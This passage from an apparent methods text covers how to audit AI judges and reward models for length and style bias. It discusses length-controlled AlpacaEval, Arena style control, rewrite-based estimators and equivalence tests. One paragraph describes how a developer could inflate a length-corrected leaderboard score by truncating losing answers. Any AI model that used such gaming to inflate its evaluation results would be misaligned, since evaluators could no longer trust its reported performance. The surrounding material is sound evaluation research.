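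Finally, a partial correlation needs a confidence interval. With 200 unrelated answers, the usual 95% interval for the surviving agreement of .14 runs from .00 to .27, and the interval for the excess dependence of .58 runs from .48 to .66. Answers to the same prompt are usually related, though, so 20 answers to each of 50 prompts contain much less information than 1,000 unrelated answers. The standard solution is to draw 50 prompts at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each one, recalculate the partial correlation, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If the analysis corrects for reliability, each repeat should recalculate that correction too.

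### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Chatbot leaderboards have used regression to adjust their rankings for response length. The regression predicts verdicts from several variables at once, including length. Like a partial correlation, it estimates the effect of each variable with the others held constant, so the leaderboard can then remove the estimated effect of length.

AlpacaEval is an automated leaderboard on which a model answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its average probability of winning. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that developers could raise this score by asking the model for longer answers. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail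 as possible.

To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta \text{length}}{\text{sd}(\Delta \text{length})}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models. The middle term is the effect of the difference in length between the two answers, and the tanh function flattens it so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over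 all 805 instructions. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

After the correction, the baseline model scored 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the detailed one, a much narrower range than before. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Most models with long answers fell, including one using best-of-16 selection, which dropped eight places.

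Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. The *length-balanced* win rate averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with that for shorter ones. The *length-normalised* win rate divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, standard and detailed prompts | Points gained by truncating answers |
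|---|---|---|---|
| Original win rate | .94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | .98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | .96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | .95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The first column compares each ranking with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The rise from .94 to .98 is based on 38 models and had a bootstrap p-value of .07, so it is suggestive at best. Chatbot Arena's operators reported a few months later that voters also favoured longer answers, so the human ranking shared some of the bias that the correction was meant to remove. The results for concise and detailed prompts are better evidence because the researchers changed the length themselves, though the detailed prompt might have changed more about the answers than their length.

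The last column shows how someone could exploit a correction. A cheating developer keeps the answers that beat the baseline and are similar to it in length, and cuts all the others to a few characters. Short answers then lose and answers of normal length win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well if its answers were longer. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the win rate was 3.7% before the length correction and 25.9% after it. They reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% by adding a penalty that discourages the regression from relying on length. The length-balanced rate was much easier to exploit, because a few good answers could make up an entire group.

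### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and sets the probability that A beats B to logistic(β_A − β_B). *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, which ran the site, added terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. It divides each difference by the total for the two answers, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

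Adjusting for style changed the ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The estimated effects also depended on which features were in the regression:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | .249 | .031 | .024 | .019 |
| Formatting only | | .111 | .044 | .056 |
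| Length only | .267 | | | |

Lists seem to matter more than three times as much when length is left out of the regression, because answers with lists tend to be longer and the regression attributes some of the effect of length to lists. When features in a regression are closely related, a small coefficient for one of them is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless. It is safer to test related features together, by comparing how well the regression predicts votes with and without the whole group. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor, yet controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up to 8th, while controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th. A model's change in rank depends on how its answers differ from its competitors' as well as on the size of the coefficients.

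This adjustment applies to human votes, whereas AlpacaEval's applies to an automated score. If voters like lists because lists are easier to read, adjusting for lists removes something they value.

This regression has the same problem as the perfect-score example, because its only measure of quality is which model wrote the answer. A model's answers vary in quality, and its longer ones may be better. If so, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of quality, and the adjustment subtracts too much from the scores of models that write long answers. LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

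Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. A program can count emoji exactly, but another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled the tone. Any errors in those labels leave part of the effect of tone in the ranking, just as the ratings of how hot it felt left part of the effect of temperature in Westfall and Yarkoni's simulation.

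Arena has since added some adjustments and dropped others. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it returned its leaderboard for search-based answers to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began counting votes from direct chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. A staff member's reply to a user's bug report, andreferretti's *Text style control is out of sync*, indicates that Arena still maintained a style-controlled text ranking in 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a style control for its own leaderboard of user preferences.

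## What if length or brightness is part of quality?

A longer answer can be better because it says more. A recipe that gives the oven temperature is longer and better than one that omits it. Similarly, a photograph can be worse because it is too dark to show the subject's face. In such cases, controlling for length or brightness removes real differences in quality from the comparison.

The loss can be large. Suppose that an answer's quality is the number of relevant facts in it, that quality and length correlate at .90, and that human ratings measure quality perfectly. A grader counts the facts with some random error, so its score correlates .90 with quality and .90 × .90 = .81 with length. It gives no credit for words as such. Yet its surviving agreement with people, after controlling for length, is much lower than .90:

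$$r_{SH\cdot L} = \frac{.90 - .81 \times .90}{\sqrt{(1-.81^2)(1-.90^2)}} = .67$$

Excess dependence is 0 here because the human ratings already account for everything that length contributes, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the grader partly measures length.

Economists call a variable a "bad control" when adding it to a regression makes the estimate worse. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) describes how to deal with this problem using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects.

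### Three causal diagrams

Longer answers might get higher scores for at least three reasons.

Length may be *part of quality*. The causal arrows then run from length to quality and from quality to the score. A longer answer has room for the steps a reader needs, and those steps raise the score.

Length and quality may have a *common cause*. A model with more knowledge of a subject may write longer answers and make fewer mistakes, but adding words to its answers wouldn't make them more accurate. Similarly, a skilled photographer may both light and compose a scene well, but brightening a badly composed picture doesn't fix its composition.

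The effect may instead be *score-only*, meaning length raises the score directly but does not affect quality.

The table shows what each diagram predicts for an imperfect grader if human ratings measure quality without error or bias.

| | Part of quality | Common cause | Score-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and score | Correlated | Correlated | Correlated |
| Feature and human ratings | Correlated | Correlated | Uncorrelated |
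| Feature and score, controlling for human ratings | Uncorrelated | Uncorrelated | Correlated |
| Score and human ratings, controlling for the feature | Weaker than before | Weaker than before | Stronger than before |
| Score after an edit that increases the feature | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Human ratings after the same edit | Rise | No change | No change |

The correlations in the table can't show whether a feature is part of quality or only shares a common cause with it, and a bigger sample wouldn't help. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000) point out in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect* that an effect passing through an intermediate variable is statistically identical to confounding. Telling the two apart from correlations requires knowledge of the subject. An experiment can also distinguish them, because editing the length of a finished answer doesn't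 change the common cause.

But lengthening an answer can also mislead researchers who look only at the score, because the score rises whether the added length improves the answer or only raises the score. To tell which happened, they need people to rate both the original and the longer version. If the added length makes the answer somewhat better but the score also rewards length itself, the score will rise by more than the human ratings justify.

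The effect of length on quality also depends on what is added to an answer. A worked example may improve it, but repeating its list won't. Epidemiologists face a similar problem in research on obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses an argument by Hernán and Taubman that reducing people's body mass index may affect mortality differently depending on whether they exercise or have liposuction. The effect of "lower body mass index" is therefore undefined until someone specifies the method.

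*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a partial solution. If several treatments reduce weight through different mechanisms and improve health by similar amounts, weight loss itself is more likely to be the cause. A similar test for a grader would lengthen the same answers in several unrelated ways, such as adding repetition, wordier phrasing or irrelevant background. If the score rises by a similar amount each time and human ratings don't rise, the grader probably rewards length.

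### Separating length from information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that AI judges favour long answers mainly because those answers contain more information. They assume that the quality a judge perceives is proportional to the sum of two parts:

$$Q \propto D + H$$

*Desirability*, D, is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on properties such as consistency and toxicity and, by definition, does not depend on length. *Information mass*, H, is the amount of information in the answer given the instruction, measured as conditional entropy.

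They tested desirability and information mass separately on the AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-4 wrote the answers and judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate meant no effect. In the first experiment, they changed desirability and kept information mass as constant as they could. Answers that GPT-4 wrote to be biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail won far less than half the time. They also pasted three copies of an answer together, which triples its length and adds no information. The win rate fell below 50%, so this judge didn't reward length that came from simple repetition, but it could still reward padding that is harder to notice.

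In the second experiment they asked for concise or detailed answers. Information mass and win rate both rose from concise to ordinary to detailed.

They then had GPT-4 write reference answers in five 200-word length bands, up to 1,000 words, and compared each test answer with the reference from its own band. People judged both versions of the comparison. The table gives win rates, including those for a "quality enhancement" prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

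| Answers | People, usual reference | GPT-4, usual reference | People, similar length | GPT-4, similar length | AlpacaEval's length-controlled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

With the usual reference, GPT-4 and people favored detailed answers over concise ones by almost the same margin, about 50 points for GPT-4 and 51 for people. Matching the length roughly halved the gap for both. The remaining gap still partly reflects length, because two answers in the same length band can differ by almost 200 words.

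The length-controlled win rate estimates the win rate at equal length, so comparing it with people's verdicts at similar length is fairer than comparing it with the human win rate, as Hu and colleagues do. They criticise it for differing from the human win rate by 24 points for concise answers. It differs from people's verdicts at similar length by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, while GPT-4's own verdicts at similar length differ from them by about 1 point.

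The experiments don't prove that longer answers are preferred mainly because they contain more information. Entropy rises with length and counts irrelevant as well as useful content, and asking for detail probably changes an answer's style too. The paper also reports that ten reward models all scored detailed answers highest and concise answers lowest on average. It calls this length bias, yet it attributes the same ordering in GPT-4's verdicts to information. Without human ratings of content at each length, length bias or information could explain either result.

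Hu and colleagues tested the TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, most of the improvement remained when answers were compared with references of similar length. The largest model's answers became 45% longer, and its win rate rose 8.3 points against the usual reference and 7.0 points against length-matched references. The two smaller models gained 6.5 and 4.7 points against the usual reference, and 5.1 and 3.2 points against length-matched references.

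### Reward models that ignore length

Early work on reward models treated length only as a source of bias. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew a causal diagram in which length distorts what a reward model learns about people's preferences. They trained a small second model to capture the length bias, then discarded that model before reinforcement learning.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that such methods also discard people's legitimate preferences about length. They say people usually want a longer answer to a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five", but a direct answer to a question about what makes garlic spicy.

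The ALBM paper compares four reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open questions. The first had ordinary training. The second learned from data balanced so that length didn't predict which answer people chose. The third, Odin, learned separate rewards for quality and length but used only the quality reward. The fourth, the paper's own ALBM, used both rewards and decided from the prompt how much length should count. The last column of the table below averages the two failure rates.

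| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures when people chose the longer answer | Failures when people chose the shorter answer | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | .51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 41.8% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 42.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 38.5% |

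Bu and colleagues call the pairs where people chose the longer answer "length-sensitive" and conclude that debiasing hurts when length matters. But they sorted the pairs by which answer won, not by whether the prompt called for detail. Choosing at random would get half of these pairs wrong, and any model that stops favouring length will fail on them more often than before, even if length had nothing to do with why people chose the longer answer.

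The average failure rate is more informative because it gives both groups equal weight, so a model gains nothing from a general preference for length. By that measure, the ordinary model and the two debiased ones are about equal. The debiased models' overall accuracy fell because longer answers won more often in this dataset. Longer answers might have won because they were better or because the annotators were biased towards length, and we can't tell which from the same annotators' choices. ALBM's lower average failure rate is some evidence that the right weight for length depends on the prompt.

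Data from four online forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice support this more directly. The correlation between human ratings and length differed between forums. Bu and colleagues lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM's reliance on length followed the human pattern across forums more closely than Odin's or the ordinary model's did.

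They also used the reward models to train chatbots, with GPT-4o as the judge. The chatbot trained with ALBM beat the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, although its answers were on average 13% shorter. A bias toward longer answers in the judge can't explain that result, but it could explain why the chatbot trained on balanced data, whose answers were less than half as long as the ordinary one's, won only 25% and lost 45%.

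Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to separate the effects of length and content in the training data. They generate some pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content. Training on both kinds reduced the reward model's length bias and led to more concise outputs. This method doesn't depend on which lengths happened to be preferred in a dataset, but someone still has to decide when two answers have similar content.

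### When the feature sways people too

If longer answers impress people without being better, people will rate an answer higher after an edit makes it longer, and so will a grader trained on their ratings. The results will look the same as if length were part of quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with being better or more comprehensive.

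In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested for a similar bias towards assertive writing. They instructed five language models to answer in different styles, such as cautious or authoritative, and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of about 60 answers per style themselves, as a stand-in for expert ratings.

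| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. With such small samples, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. The researchers' ratings weren't independent, because they had written the hypothesis they were testing.

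Assertiveness also correlated .68 with overall quality ratings from a separate group. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers might sound more assertive. The experiment can still identify a bias because the definition of a factual error doesn't depend on tone. The study's finding on length is weaker. People rated longer answers higher until repetition became a problem, but the researchers didn't vary length independently of content.

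### Choosing what to check against

When crowdworkers miss errors, a study can use expert raters instead. Experts take longer and cost more, so the study can usually afford fewer ratings, which makes its estimates less precise. Experts' tastes can also differ from other people's. For example, a professional photographer may prefer a muted picture that most viewers find dull.

Another approach is to make the outputs similar in length or format before people rate them, as Hu and colleagues did with their length bands. They acknowledge that fitting an answer to a given length may change its meaning or quality. Matching lengths also hides a model's failure to choose a suitable length, which is part of answering well. In one of their examples, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a needlessly long answer to a shorter reference, while people preferred the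 reference. When the reference was also long, GPT-4 and people agreed, but the model that wrote the answer was no longer marked down for writing far too much.

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by using tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or programs that must pass tests. They can then vary the length of an answer while keeping its correctness fixed. But a correct answer can still be hard to follow, and most questions about how good a photograph looks have no such check. A grader may also be less biased when it can verify the answer.

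The last option is to state what the score is for and define nuisance features by that purpose. If the criterion is whether every claim is true, length is a nuisance. If it is whether the answer covers four requested points, the answer needs some length, and only the excess is a nuisance. If the user asked for no more than 50 words, length is part of the criterion. Similarly, a very dark picture fails if it is meant to show who was at a party, but it may be right for a prompt that asks for a street during a power cut.

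In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a feature as spurious if, once we know the prompt and the other measured features, the expected true reward on the audit distribution doesn't depend on it. Length may therefore be relevant when it is the only feature measured, because it carries information about how many facts an answer contains, but become spurious once researchers count the facts directly. It may also be spurious on one set of prompts and relevant on another. Lamparth and colleagues add that preference data alone can't fully identify which features are causally relevant, so the criterion has to come from somewhere else.

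Stating a criterion narrows the audit, since a grader that passes on accuracy may still reward length when it judges helpfulness. Raters also struggle to apply one criterion at a time. Hosking and colleagues showed people some answers paired with the wrong prompt and told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the raters still marked those answers as less factual. Stating criteria can also change people's overall opinions. In the same study, people who had first checked answers for a list of errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely than those of people who hadn't seen the list.

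## How do you change one feature of a text and leave its quality alone?

If lengthening an answer without improving it raises its score, the grader rewards length. But it is hard to lengthen an answer without making it better or worse, because nearly every edit that adds words also changes something else about the text.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model favours wordy answers. She first has to choose one way to lengthen them, since repetition, background and worked examples may each affect the score differently. She chooses wordier phrasing that adds about 30% to the word count but no new facts. She edits a few hundred answers this way, by hand or with a language model, and shows each original and its edited version to people who don't know which is which. She keeps only the pairs they judge equally good. The reward model then scores both versions as answers to the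 same prompt, and she subtracts the original's score from the edited version's.

The tester analyzes the difference in score between the edited and unedited versions of each answer because scores usually vary much more from one answer to another than between two versions of the same answer. If the two versions' scores correlate at .95, comparing edited answers with a separate set of unedited ones would take about 20 times as many answers in each group as she needs pairs.

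### Checking that an edit is harmless

Chen and colleagues had trouble with this check in their August 2026 preprint on how AI judges assess scientific claims. Their criterion was whether a claim goes further than its evidence. They had a language model make 190 edits that were supposed to leave this unchanged. Some edits changed the formatting, made the wording more formal or reordered the clauses. The rest lengthened the sentence with wordier syntax or a clause that restated something the sentence had already named. Three annotators, who didn't know which version had been edited, judged whether either one claimed more than the evidence supported.

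The annotators agreed with each other at least 97% of the time on the edits to formatting, formality and order. Agreement fell to 69% for wordier syntax and 40% for restatements. Chen and colleagues had set a minimum of 75% in advance, so they dropped both edits that changed length.

Part of the problem was that the language model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but assert something new. In a first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most annotators saw a change in how much was claimed in 67.4% of them. Rewording the instructions three times didn't stop this, but a simple program that rejected such phrases cut the share to 10.9%.

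Agreement stayed low even then, because one annotator usually thought that adding a clause to explain a term changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The instructions hadn't covered this case. So it can be unclear whether an edit that adds words is harmless, even for one sentence and one narrow criterion.

### What else a rewrite changes

Editing hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it. The model rewrites the whole text instead of inserting words into it, and it tends to write clean, well-formatted prose. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) report in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only the feature under study. When a text was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it.

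One of their examples is a forum post about video games, typed mostly in lower case. GPT-4o's longer version had proper capitals and a more formal tone, and the score from ArmoRM, a reward model, rose from .117 to .155. When GPT-4o then shortened its own version, the text stayed tidy and formal, and the score fell only to .147, so most of the increase remained.

This suggests a way to separate length from tidying, which is to compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original.

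### Rewriting twice

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It estimates an *average treatment effect*, which is how much the score would change on average if a single feature of each answer changed and everything else stayed the same. For length, let Y(1) be the long version of an answer and Y(0) the short version, with X the prompt and R the score:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

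A dataset contains only one version of each answer, either short or long. The *naive estimator* subtracts the average score of the short answers from the average score of the long ones, so it includes the effect of anything else that differs between the two groups. The *single-rewrite estimator* uses a language model to write the missing version and compares its score with the original's, so it includes the effect of any tidying the model does as it rewrites.

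RATE has the model rewrite each answer to the opposite length and then rewrite the result back. Let Re(y, 1) be a longer rewrite of answer y and Re(y, 0) a shorter one. Leaving out the prompt, the difference for each answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if the original is short} \\ R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if the original is long} \end{cases}$$

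The average of these differences is the estimate.

As a toy example, suppose being long adds 0.2 to a score and being tidy adds 0.5. The dataset has equal numbers of short and long answers. All the short ones are untidy, and all the long ones are tidy. Any rewrite produces tidy text.

| Original | Original's score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | RATE difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
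| Short, untidy | 3.0 | 3.7 (long) | 3.5 (short) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Long, tidy | 3.7 | 3.5 (short) | 3.7 (long) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The naive estimate is 3.7 − 3.0 = 0.7, and the single-rewrite estimate is the average of 0.7 and 0.2, or 0.45. RATE gives the correct 0.2 because both texts in each comparison are tidy.

A single rewrite can also give the right estimate by luck. If the long originals were untidy too, they would score 3.2, and their single-rewrite difference would be 3.2 − 3.5 = −0.3. Averaging this with the 0.7 for the short answers gives the correct value, 0.2, but the two errors cancel only because the dataset has as many long answers as short ones.

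RATE also gives separate estimates for originally short and originally long answers. These can differ, for example if a reward model rewards length only up to a point. If the score will be used in training and the worry is that the model will learn to pad short answers, I expect the estimate for short answers to matter more.

### When the second rewrite doesn't help

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the estimate is right on average and gets more precise as the dataset grows. They describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions showing that the method can work, not as a guarantee that it will.

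The first assumption is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it shortens an answer as when it lengthens one. The assumption fails if lengthening tends to add a bulleted list and shortening tends to remove it. If the list adds 0.3 to the score in the toy example, RATE gives 0.5 instead of 0.2, because only the long version has the list.

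It also fails if every rewrite makes the text more polished. Suppose the second rewrite adds another 0.1 for polish. The difference then falls to 0.1 for originally short answers and rises to 0.3 for originally long ones. These errors cancel in a balanced dataset but not in one with mostly short answers.

The second assumption is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score whatever the length of the answer. Suppose instead that extra length raises the reward model's score by 0.2 for tidy answers and has no effect for untidy ones. RATE still estimates 0.2 because it compares only tidy texts, but lengthening the untidy originals would not change their scores. The estimate is then correct only for tidy text, which may be good enough for a reward model that will mostly score the output of another language model.

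Even when both assumptions hold, people still have to compare the quality of the two rewrites, because the longer one may contain useful explanation. It also helps to report their difference in word count, because comparing rewrites of nearly the same length can't show much about how length affects the score.

### Testing the estimator

Reber and colleagues checked RATE on cases where they already knew the effect. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score but the first letter should not affect it, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be about zero. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6, then −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again after the second rewrite.

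In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects whether a review is positive, whose score shouldn't depend on length. They selected reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's barely moved.

Another experiment estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while making helpful answers in the dataset increasingly complex. The naive estimate grew as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased. The estimates from both rewriting methods changed much less, and RATE's changed the least.

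The typo test is an easy one for RATE, because GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it rewrites a text. Stability is also weaker evidence than accuracy. If lengthening always added a list, RATE would be wrong by the same amount in every version of the dataset. The tests are therefore evidence that RATE corrects for features that happen to accompany length in the data, but not that it corrects for changes the rewriter makes only when lengthening a text.

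The method is at least cheap. Two rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

### Effect sizes and equivalence tests

A difference of .02 could be large or trivial, depending on how much the scores vary. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores makes it comparable across reward models, which is why Reber and colleagues report standardised effects.

The RATE paper also prints eight randomly chosen forum answers with ArmoRM's scores for the original and both rewrites. The original scores have a standard deviation of .025. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an average length effect of .019, or 0.74 standard deviations. RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives an average of .002, or 0.08 standard deviations, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.27.

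The RATE result isn't significantly different from zero, but this doesn't show that length has no effect on ArmoRM's scores, because the data are also compatible with an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. A study with few answers will often find no significant effect even when the grader has a serious bias.

An *equivalence test* can show that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher decides in advance what counts as too small, such as anything within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. She then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the effect is 0.1 or more and the other against the possibility that it is −0.1 or less. If both reject at the 5% level, she can conclude that the effect lies between those limits. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between them. The eight answers fail this test. If their scatter is typical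 and length has no effect, about 75 answers would give an 80% chance of passing.

The limits should depend on how the score will be used. Suppose making an answer one standard deviation longer raises its score by 0.1 standard deviations. Under the assumptions of the earlier best-of-16 example, the chosen answer would still be about 0.18 standard deviations longer than average. That may be acceptable for choosing among 16 answers but not for a long training run.

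The same reasoning applies to the human check. If raters find no significant difference in quality between the original and edited answers, there may just have been too few raters to detect one.

Edits of the same answer, or answers to the same prompt, aren't independent, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts, as with partial correlations. Chen and colleagues resample original sentences, keeping each one's edits together. They also give each original equal weight, however many edits it has. Otherwise a sentence with several hedges would count several times in a test of removing hedges.

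### Reward Auditor

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, apply a hypothesis test to pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. They convert the gap between the two scores into the reward model's confidence in the better answer:

$$\text{confidence} = \text{logistic}\left(R(\text{better}) - R(\text{worse})\right)$$

They then edit the prompts or answers and measure how far this confidence falls. It can fall well before the reward model starts to score the wrong answer above the right one, so it is a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

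The null hypothesis is that the edit has no average effect. If so, confidence is as likely to rise as to fall with each edit. The test flips the signs of the changes in confidence at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. The test doesn't require the changes to follow a bell curve, and in these data they often didn't.

A reward model fails if the drop in score is statistically significant and its effect size exceeds a margin that the user chooses. The effect size here is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, not of the scores. An edit that lowers every score by almost the same tiny amount therefore has a huge effect size, though it would have a tiny one if the average drop were divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

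Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five changed the answers, by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating it, or both translating and restructuring it. With ten separate tests at the 5% level, a model with no weakness would still have up to a 40% chance of failing at least one, so they use a correction that limits the proportion of false alarms.

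The paper states that 21 of the 26 models failed on chat prompts under both kinds of edit, but by its own significance marks, 15 failed under both and 22 under at least one. Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models, synonyms in 20, Markdown in nine and lengthening in four. The models were much more stable on maths and code.

The 22 models that passed may still be sensitive to length. Suppose the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 1. If lengthening both adds 0.5 to each score, the gap is still 1 and confidence doesn't change, so a reward model with a fixed bonus for length passes. The test also counts only drops in confidence as failures, so one model passed even though it became more confident when the answers were longer.

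Some of the edits may not have been harmless, either. Zang and colleagues introduce synonym replacement and translation as style changes that preserve meaning, but say when discussing the results that both alter the "semantic core" of the answer. If the edits made the better and worse answers harder to tell apart, a reward model should become less confident.

The researchers trained chatbots with ten of the reward models, five that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly. For each reward model, they trained one chatbot on clean data and another on data with similar edits, and GPT-5 compared the two. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more often the chatbot trained on edited data lost (a rank correlation of −.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy predicted these losses much less well (−.26). But choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate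 a correlation, and the test included only ten models.

For these ten models, the researchers set the margin at the largest effect that wasn't statistically significant. A margin chosen this way adds little to the significance test, and it can't be used to decide which effects are too small to matter. If a model passes Reward Auditor, the test found no clear evidence of a drop. Showing that any drop is acceptably small would require an equivalence test, or a one-sided version of it.

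### Why a stable score isn't enough

A grader that gives every answer 7 out of 10 would pass every test so far, including an equivalence test.

This is why Chen and colleagues pair invariance with sensitivity. They call the two numbers a judge's validity profile and write them as S and R:

$$S = P\left(J(x) = J(T_{\text{harmless}}\,x)\right) \qquad R = P\left(J(x) \neq J(T_{\text{meaningful}}\,x)\right)$$

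J is the judge's verdict, x is the original text and T is an edit. A grader that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither number limits the other, so testing a judge on additional harmless edits doesn't measure its sensitivity, R.

They argue that no single number can replace the pair. An average gives the constant grader and the one that always changes its verdict the same score of .5. Giving invariance more weight is worse, because with a weight of .8 the constant grader scores .80, almost as much as the .82 that the seven judges in their study would get on average.

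But their argument rules out only some summaries. The minimum and the harmonic mean of the two numbers are both 0 for each useless grader, so either would reject them. The better reason to report both numbers is that they point to different problems. A judge with S = .95 and R = .40 misses real changes, while one with those values reversed reacts to irrelevant changes. Any symmetric summary gives the two judges the same score.

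Judges also differ in how readily they change a verdict, so comparing their sensitivity directly would be unfair. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade and converted the grades to verdicts themselves, choosing a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance high. At those cut-offs, invariance averaged .945 and sensitivity averaged .319. Sensitivity ranged from .093 for Llama 4 Scout to .561 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so even the best judge missed about 44% of the meaningful changes.

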